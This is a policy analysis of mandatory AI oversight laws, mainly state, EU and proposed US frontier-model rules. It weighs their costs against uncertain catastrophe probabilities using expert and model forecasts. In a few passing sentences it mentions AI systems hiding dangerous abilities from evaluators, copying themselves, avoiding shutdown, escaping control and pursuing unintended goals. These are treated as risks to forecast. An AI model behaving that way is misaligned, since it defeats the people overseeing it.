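# Justifying compulsory AI oversight when its benefits are uncertain

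## What a mandate is and what its justification must show

Mandatory AI oversight means laws that require the companies building the most capable AI systems to report on those systems, let outsiders check them, or stay within limits on how they build them. These systems, called frontier models, are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what anyone can build, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws, and more bills are before the US Congress and the Massachusetts legislature. Legislators are mostly concerned with rare and very large harms. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts proposal covers events that leave at least 50 people dead or badly hurt, or that destroy property worth $1 billion or more.

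A law that makes AI oversight compulsory burdens developers from a known date. They pay evaluators, assign staff to answer the evaluators' questions and may release models later. The value of preventing a disaster depends on how likely it was, and informed people's estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of a hundred or more. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to settle the disagreement, and a legislature that waits for one will be too late to prevent the catastrophes that supply it. A justification therefore has to show that the duty is worth imposing even though the harm may never come, and it has to persuade at least some of the people who doubt that it will.

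### Four legal duties that are easy to confuse

A mandate here means a legal duty that a developer cannot decline. This report considers two such duties, mandatory evaluations and compute caps. The same statutes also contain reporting duties and compute thresholds, and public debate tends to conflate all four, though they require very different things of a company.

A reporting duty requires the developer to disclose information to the public or a regulator. Usually the developer must publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and must report serious incidents within a fixed time. The developer does its own testing and writes its own reports.

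A mandatory evaluation is a legally required test or audit of a model or developer for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. An outsider usually carries it out, and the developer must give that person or organization access to its files and sometimes its models. The term covers two kinds of inspection. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework said it would do, so a company with a weak framework can still pass. In a risk evaluation, the evaluator judges whether the model is dangerous, whatever the framework says. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, told Ryan that the audits in Illinois resemble a yearly car inspection, with a look at the brake lights and wipers, while the evaluations that Massachusetts is considering would be more like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. Fowler meant this as a complaint, but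 it describes the difference fairly.

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, often counted in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The threshold alone doesn't ban further training, but a developer that crosses it must publish, report or submit to evaluation. Legislators like the measure because a company can work it out before training starts, though how well it identifies dangerous models is in dispute.

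A compute cap forbids developers from using more than a stated amount of compute for training or for AI research. A pause is the extreme case. Some proposals to pace frontier development would work this way. The cap applies regardless of test results, so a company whose model has passed every evaluation still may not train the next one beyond the limit. Officials enforcing a cap also have to know how developers are using their chips, which is harder to check than whether a report has appeared on a website.

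### The law in early December 2026

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties and must publish a framework. Critical safety incidents must be reported within 15 days, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, was stricter. It would have required yearly audits by independent assessors, incident reports within 72 hours, and penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for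 later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's law closely follows SB 53 but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to the Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These compliance audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

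The European Union's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of these laws. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. They amount to mandatory evaluation, although the Act leaves much of the testing to the developer.

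The Massachusetts Senate has passed a more demanding amendment. Its text, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), requires a yearly compliance audit and a separate independent risk evaluation at least once every 120 days. Evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models. They would have to judge how far those models can automate AI research and state whether they disagree with the developer's own account of the risk. The developer may pay them at market rates, but may not make the payment depend on the findings. Evaluators must publish a version of each report within 30 days of delivering it. Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

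The provision may not become law. It is part of an economic development bill, and the House version, which passed by 148 votes to 2, has no AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July. It will die with the session unless they agree on a text and both chambers pass it by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

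Federal mandates exist only as bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees that day. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the present term ends on 3 January. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce who would license "independent verification organizations" to examine developers, and who could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. As the Foundation for American Innovation reads the bill, large developers would only have to be certified as complying with their chosen framework, while a licensed verifier would judge whether very large developers' safety practices are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could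 suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

Trahan has since released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two rival proposals that appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Department's secretary block a release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, hold developers to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is such an input, so this draft comes closest of the American bills to a compute cap. Neither the state laws nor the EU Act contains a cap. Most of the draft's measures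 would take effect 18 months after it passed.

### The consequentialist case as a sum

The usual defence of these laws is consequentialist. Consequentialism is the view that what makes an action right or wrong is its results, and on that view a mandate is justified if people do better with it than without it. Since nobody knows the results in advance, the defender weights each by its probability:

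**expected net benefit = (probability of harm × effectiveness × loss) − cost**

The probability is the chance of the harm over a stated period if the mandate does not pass. This no-mandate baseline includes whatever developers would do voluntarily. Effectiveness is the fraction of the baseline risk that the mandate removes. The loss is the size of the harm in money, with deaths and injuries converted at the rates regulators use. The cost is everything people give up because of the mandate, over the same period. Legislatures seldom have to write down such a calculation, though regulatory agencies often do.

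In an invented example, a certain kind of AI disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening over the next ten years and would do $100 billion of damage. Mandatory evaluations would remove a tenth of that risk and cost $40 million. Without the mandate, the expected loss is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The mandate would reduce it by $100 million, so its expected net benefit is $60 million after costs.

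A mandate can be fully justified by the formula and still look like waste to almost everyone who lives under it. The chance that this mandate prevents a disaster is a tenth of 1 percent. In the other 999 cases out of 1,000, the country spends its $40 million and gets no visible benefit, because either no disaster was coming or one came anyway. A quiet decade or a single disaster is therefore weak evidence about whether the law was a good idea.

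Now suppose a sceptic puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent and a pessimist puts it at 10 percent. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but the sceptic gets an expected benefit of $10 million and a net loss of $30 million, while the pessimist gets a net gain of $960 million.

Even when people agree on the numbers, a positive net benefit does not show that the mandate is the best choice. Suppose a plain reporting duty would remove 8 percent of the risk for $5 million. Its net benefit would be $75 million, which is more than the evaluations yield, because moving from reporting to evaluations adds $20 million of expected benefit but $35 million of cost. The defender of a mandate therefore has to compare it with the next milder measure as well as with doing nothing.

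Multiplying the average risk by the average effectiveness of oversight can also mislead. Suppose there is an even chance that future models can hide dangerous abilities from testers. If they can, the risk is 2 percent and evaluations remove none of it. If they cannot, evaluations would remove a fifth of any risk, but there is none. The average risk is 1 percent and the average effectiveness is 10 percent, as in the first example, but this mandate prevents nothing. A mandate's benefit depends on how well oversight works in the situations where the danger is real.

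### Two meanings of "uncertain benefit"

People who object that a mandate's benefits are uncertain usually mean the benefits of oversight, since the harm might never have come or the evaluators might have missed it. The benefits of the AI that oversight delays are also uncertain. If a law holds back new medicines, cheaper services or better software defences for a month, people lose a month of their benefits, and that loss belongs under cost in the formula.

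OpenAI's case against the Massachusetts provision is of this kind. According to Ryan, the company warns that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the dangers lawmakers fear. If so, the delay would deprive users of some benefit and leave some of the risk in place, and a careful analyst would count each effect only once. But the warning needs a mechanism, because the amendment doesn't make releases wait for an evaluator's report. Any delay would have to be indirect, for example because the same engineers prepare releases and answer evaluators. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so review could delay a release directly.

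Suppose the evaluations in the invented example delay one model by a month, and that the model would have been worth $50 million to its users in that month. The mandate's cost rises from $40 million to $90 million, and its net benefit falls to $10 million. If the month was worth $200 million, the mandate has a net loss of $140 million. If the model turns out to be a disappointment, the net benefit stays close to the original $60 million. Doubt about AI's benefits therefore strengthens the case for oversight, while doubt about its harms weakens it.

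People who expect AI to become enormously capable tend to give high figures for both the damage it could do and the value of having it sooner, while people who think it overrated give low figures for both. A strong belief in AI progress is therefore not enough by itself to determine whether the damage a mandate could prevent outweighs the value lost through delay.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The formula requires a probability, and some probabilities are based on much better evidence than others. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer pricing fire cover faces risk in this sense, because it has records of many thousands of similar houses and two competent actuaries will arrive at similar figures.

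Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes did much to popularize the term in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study of long-term policy, and they included disagreement over how the system works and how to value its outcomes. AI oversight involves both ordinary and deep uncertainty. A company can estimate the price of an audit as it would any other business expense. The chance that a model not yet built will escape its developer's control is deeply uncertain, because experts disagree about how it could happen as well as how likely it is.

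Some decision theorists reply that the distinction between risk and deep uncertainty is overdrawn, since anyone can state the odds at which they would bet, and those odds will serve as a probability. That is a reasonable answer for a person deciding alone, but a legislature acts for millions of people whose odds differ, and it has no obvious right to choose one person's odds for everyone. Informed people who apply the formula can agree on an answer under risk, but under deep uncertainty each of them gets a different one.

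The break-even calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. At the original cost of $40 million, the hypothetical mandate breaks even when the chance of disaster is 0.4 percent. People who put the chance at 1 percent and people who put it at 10 percent can therefore vote the same way. The vote depends on whether people think the chance is above or below 0.4 percent.

### Why compulsion needs more than a pledge does

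The United States already has a voluntary alternative to a mandate. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

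A company can choose to sign a voluntary pledge and can withdraw if the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong. A mandate binds even companies that reject the forecast, and they may well be right. Because a mandate applies one judgment to every developer, a mistake affects the whole industry until the legislature corrects it. Enforcement also requires officials with the power to punish, who may misuse that power. The formula can account for some of these drawbacks. But a mandate also overrides people's own judgment, and many think this needs further justification even when the formula gives a slightly positive result.

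In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that all restraint is an evil in itself, but that society may restrain trade because trade affects other people. On this view, a restriction on trade is wrong only when it fails to produce the results people wanted from it. The same reasoning applies to frontier AI, because most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt have made no agreement with the developer and have no say in how it tests its models. This answers the objection that government has no business intervening at all, but a defender of a mandate must still show that the mandate would work.

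The defender must also show that the mandate would work better than the pledge. If companies would hire competent auditors anyway, the baseline is already safer. In the invented example, the mandate might then remove only another 3 percent of the risk, for an expected benefit of about $30 million, though its extra cost would also fall because the companies would already be paying for audits. If the pledges would lapse as soon as a rival pulled ahead, nearly all of the risk reduction would come from the mandate. A company may even want to be bound by law, provided its competitors are too. In September, OpenAI endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, which CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind.

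A mandate's defender has to prove more for some duties than for others. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Someone can accept that without believing much about catastrophe, since publishing a framework costs little and a mistaken reporting rule does little damage. A risk evaluation every 120 days costs more, and justifying it requires some confidence that evaluators can find what they are looking for. A compute cap could hold back useful AI along with dangerous AI, so its defender has to forecast both the harm and the lost benefits, and has to impose the cap on developers who accept neither forecast.

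## Estimating the chance of serious harm

The sceptic and the pessimist in the invented example disagreed only about the probability of disaster. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so an analyst who needs that probability has to collect judgments from experts, practised forecasters and, lately, AI models, and then decide how far to trust them. The analyst also has to define the event exactly, because a good deal of the apparent disagreement comes from people estimating the probability of different events.

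### Current forecasts and the events they refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions in successive waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The Institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and dealt with serious harm. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years.

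In September the Institute added machine forecasts through its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four leading models answer similar questions. The headline figure is the median of their answers (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Each model generates its own web searches and uses the results to produce a probability with a short rationale. The exercise runs weekly (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

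*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a late-2025 Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts rated each of 24 kinds of AI risk separately, assuming business as usual.

| Who answered | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, median expert | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
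| AIRO, median of four models | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| LEAP, median expert | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 |
| LEAP, median superforecaster | The same | 70% by 2050 |
| LEAP, general public | The same | 35% by 2050 |
| Delphi study, 272 experts | One kind of AI risk causes, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion of losses | Over 10% by 2030, for 18 of the 24 kinds |

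The LEAP experts gave a 2 percent chance of one event by 2050 and a 62 percent chance of another, smaller one. The smaller event is much closer to what the Massachusetts amendment covers, although the amendment's threshold for property damage is a hundred times lower. The probability in the formula should match the event under discussion, so it is a mistake to use 62 percent for the end of civilization or 0.3 percent to argue against a law about fifty deaths. The size of the loss also depends on the event, so a likely small harm may justify less oversight than an unlikely vast one.

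LEAP participants also estimated when the smaller event would happen, if it happens at all. On that condition, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25 percent chance by 2031. Allowing for the possibility that it never happens, the experts' chances fall to roughly 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave more than 10 percent to each of 18 risks over roughly the five years to 2031, even with a threshold of a million deaths instead of fifty. Their results are useful for ranking risks, but an analyst should not add them up, because the categories overlap. One cyberattack could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive pressure. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent, but with enough overlap it could be little more than 10 percent, which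 fits the LEAP answers.

A median also doesn't show how far people differ. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. The AIRO models' answers for 2050 run from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra), a narrow range compared with human forecasts. This is poor evidence that they are converging on the truth, because all four models at launch came from Anthropic or OpenAI, they probably learned from much of the same text, and they can find the LEAP results online. In July a model matched superforecasters on the Institute's own forecasting benchmark, which is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve soon but only weak evidence of skill on questions about 2050.

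Forecasts also differ from what the formula requires, which is the chance of harm if the mandate does not pass. Forecasters usually predict the world as they expect it to be, including any new laws. The median LEAP expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some participants doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10 percent threshold because smaller disasters would push governments to act first. If an expert puts the overall risk at 2 percent, thinks a strong mandate has an even chance of passing, and believes it would halve the risk, the correct figure for the formula is that expert's no-mandate risk of about 2.7 percent.

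Opinion surveys cannot supply the probability of serious harm. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher might hold that view while putting the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or at 30 percent, or might mainly be worried about jobs. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what worried them most. Existential threats were not the main worry for most of them, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account by the same team published by RAI UK. The team treats the answers as a guide to researchers' perceptions rather than as predictions, which seems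 right, since someone whose main worry is misinformation may still think that a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance.

### The 2022 tournament and its sequels

LEAP grew out of earlier attempts to get informed people to agree. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists from June to October 2022 to make forecasts and argue over them. They could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

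Participants in the forecasting tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the superforecasters gave more than 1 percent, and a quarter gave close to zero. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the best exercise of its kind. They also point out that the estimate of an expert at the upper quartile was at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the lower quartile.

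Superforecasters and specialists have so far been about equally accurate on other questions, so their records do not help in choosing between the two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, but both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. As individuals, though, they did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. That rule works well on most questions but would never have predicted a catastrophe.

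The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risk. Their record so far therefore gives an analyst no reason to prefer 3 percent to 0.38 percent as the probability of disaster, or the reverse.

In April and May 2023 the Institute also recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for a longer, eight-week adversarial collaboration. They forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention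 AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, so even that small drop had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The groups also agreed about much of the future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. But the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals once humans arrived. The median sceptic chose 2450 as the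 year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping events, and the median concerned participant chose 2045.

The participants looked for evidence that would be available by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do such things as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A legislature that waits for the experts to agree will probably wait a long time, but both sides said this kind of result would shift their views, and mandatory evaluations could produce it. One sceptic also thought that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

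### Should such numbers guide policy at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think not. They have no quarrel with forecasting as research, and Narayanan is a co-author of the LEAP paper. They object to governments acting on estimates of existential risk, because they think a forecaster has no good way to justify one to a doubter. (They also argue that a state should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which is a separate point about legitimacy.)

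Car insurers estimate the chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgment, but in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of these involved building a superintelligent machine or losing control of one, which are the steps forecasters are most uncertain about.

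Scientists can sometimes use theory to estimate the chance of an event that nobody has recorded. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, which lets them extrapolate to large ones. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

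That leaves personal judgment, backed by a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record cannot show whether someone overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both report the true probability of each event, except that the second never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of the better Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. Both numbers are far larger than the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament.

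They suspect that the hidden errors make the estimates too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster torn between 0.01 and 1 percent therefore has reason to report the higher figure. Averaging many forecasts will not help if most of the forecasters share a bias.

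Defenders of forecasting answer that officials make these judgments whether or not they write them down. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but readers will interpret that word in very different ways. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still explaining why it would not happen. This is a good argument for stating probabilities, but it is weaker for extinction forecasts, because wars are common enough to study and the Ukraine question had an answer within weeks.

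In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that extinction by AI has partial precedents. He divides it into three steps: someone builds an AI far more capable than people, its goals conflict with ours, and it displaces us. Machines already beat people at chess and some aspects of air combat, existing AI systems have pursued goals that their designers did not intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply these estimates. Tokson also argues that governments have long regulated risks they could not measure precisely, such as those from pandemics and genetic modification.

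Multiplying the probabilities of each step is sound if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, but the adversarial collaboration suggests that it would settle little here. Both groups put the chance of very capable AI by 2100 at about 90 percent. Given such AI, the concerned group's estimates imply a chance of roughly 23 percent that everything else necessary for the harm would happen, and the sceptics' estimates imply about 0.13 percent. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about the later steps, where the precedents are weakest, although some of it may concern the meaning of "very capable", since several sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities. Tokson notes that humans have raised the rate of extinctions to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. That makes the danger easier to take seriously, but the chance that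 one particular species will disappear cannot be inferred from a multiple of a very low rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can vouch for these estimates, and an analyst who puts 2 percent into the formula as if it were an accident rate misleads the reader. But their point about track records also applies to low numbers. If each of the tournament's 38 resolved questions had concerned an event with a true probability of 1 percent, there would have been about a two-in-three chance that none of the events happened. A forecaster who had said one in a million every time would then have had a nearly perfect score, which would get worse only after a disaster. Superforecasters' low figures for extinction are as hard to verify as the experts' higher ones, and a government that does nothing is relying on such low figures.

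The objection also loses force for smaller, more familiar events, where an analyst can defend a number in the usual way. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median LEAP expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, and analysts can check the forecast against the FBI's count for that year. The FBI's total doesn't show how much of the loss AI caused, but the $24 billion gap between the two forecasts is at least a rough estimate of what faster progress would add.

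### Combining forecasts that disagree

When experts differ, somebody has to combine their forecasts into one number or explain why not. The invented mandate discussed earlier costs $40 million and removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 billion disaster, so it breaks even if the disaster has a 0.4 percent chance of happening. If five experts put that chance at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 10 percent, the method used to combine their forecasts can decide whether the mandate is justified.

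| Method | Combined probability | Expected benefit | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2% | $20 million | −$20 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.35% | $35 million | −$5 million |
| Mean | 2.17% | $217 million | +$177 million |

The geometric mean of odds is a compromise that some forecasters favour. The analyst converts the five probabilities to odds, multiplies them, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. An extreme forecast affects this figure less than it does the ordinary mean.

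Here the mean justifies the law only because of one expert's estimate. If the most worried expert lowered their estimate from 10 percent to 1 percent, the mean would drop to 0.37 percent and would no longer justify the law. The median would stay at 0.2 percent even if that expert's estimate were 100 percent.

If the legislature thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, it should use the mean, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability of harm. A one-in-five chance that the risk is 10 percent adds 2 percentage points to the mean, whatever the other four believe. The median is safer if the legislature suspects that the fifth expert misread the question or chose the number to make a point. In the Institute's accuracy check, taking medians improved accuracy a good deal, by about one standard deviation. But the check used short-run questions, and a median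 could be far too low on rare disasters for decades before anyone noticed.

The headline figures in LEAP and AIRO are medians, so an analyst who multiplies them by a loss discounts the most worried forecasters. The mean can be substantially higher. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction, but the quartiles imply a mean of at least 3.8 percent. The true mean was probably well above that, because the calculation assumes that nobody in the top quarter gave more than 12 percent. A careful analyst would publish the individual forecasts, calculate the expected loss with both the median and the mean, and say so if the result depends on one or two people.

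### Asking "if" before asking "how likely"

A single probability of catastrophe combines beliefs about how fast AI will improve with beliefs about how dangerous it will be. Conditional forecasts separate them. LEAP participants estimated the risk of catastrophe under slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and under rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. For 2050, the median expert put the risk at 1 percent under slow progress and 5 percent under rapid progress. The ratio was much larger for 2030, with estimates of 0.08 percent and 1 percent.

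Readers can then apply their own estimate of how likely rapid progress is. Someone who gives it a 25 percent chance, and for simplicity treats every other future as slow, gets a risk of 2 percent by 2050. At 75 percent, the risk is 4 percent. Two people who accept the panel's conditional figures can differ by at most a factor of five, however much they disagree about the speed of AI progress. The hundredfold gaps must therefore come mostly from disagreement about the danger itself, and evidence about benchmarks will do little to close them.

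The weights also need care. In its first LEAP report, the Institute presented 23 percent as the chance of rapid progress. Panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, and the Institute corrected the wording after readers objected (see the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). An analyst today would also have reason to give rapid progress more weight than the panel did in June, because AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. Leading forecasters had given AI a 5 percent chance of solving it this year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

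AIRO bases its conditions on the best score on an index that combines many AI benchmarks. Each model's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when conditioned on a score at the 75th percentile of that model's forecast for March 2027. The same increase would raise the headline figure from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent.

The same technique can mislead badly when applied to the mandate itself, by asking for the risk if the law passes and the risk if it does not, because legislators are more likely to act when things already look dangerous. Suppose that the next few years are equally likely to be quiet or alarming. In quiet times the mandate passes one time in five, and the risk without it is 0.5 percent. In alarming times it passes four times in five, and the risk without it is 3 percent. The mandate always cuts the risk by a fifth, to 0.4 percent in quiet times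 and 2.4 percent in alarming times. A forecaster who knows all this will correctly report a 2 percent risk if the mandate passes and a 1 percent risk if it fails, so the law would appear to double the risk even though it reduces it.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by considering quiet and alarming times separately and comparing outcomes only under similar conditions. Real cases involve many more conditions than this one. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could help because they can work through a thousand combinations, more than any human panel would be willing to consider. But when the Institute tested AI models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement. The Institute is now testing causal forecasts on a computer strategy game, where it can reload a saved position, change one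 thing and observe the effect. AIRO's launch paper already includes preliminary forecasts for different policies, but they are weak evidence of what a mandate would do until results from such tests are available.

### Building the estimate from scenarios

Another approach is probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers in fields such as nuclear power use to trace the paths from an initial fault to a disaster and estimate how likely each one is. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose using it for general-purpose AI because they think current methods test selectively and leave many assumptions undocumented.

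*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) takes its model from insurance. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who uses only past events gives AI catastrophes no weight until the first one occurs. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios, and that insurance underwriters who had no part in the writing estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process, gradually moving events out of the unimagined category.

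The American government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, it asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium, and specified the street corner in Atlanta, the size of the explosion and the wind speed. Although no such attack had taken place, insurers could use these details to look up which buildings and workers they covered nearby.

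The mathematics in its simplest form is a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process, which treats disasters as arriving at random at a steady average rate, each with its own loss. The expected loss is then:

**expected loss = (average number of events per year × years) × average loss per event**

Suppose the underwriters receive three invented scenarios. In the first, AI-written control software brings down a regional power grid, with a 1 in 200 chance each year and a cost of $20 billion. In the second, an AI-assisted attack freezes a payments network, with a 1 in 50 chance each year and a cost of $5 billion. In the third, terrorists use a model to help make a pathogen, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and a cost of $2 trillion. The expected annual losses are $100 million, $100 million and $200 million, for a total of $400 million a year, or $4 billion over a decade.

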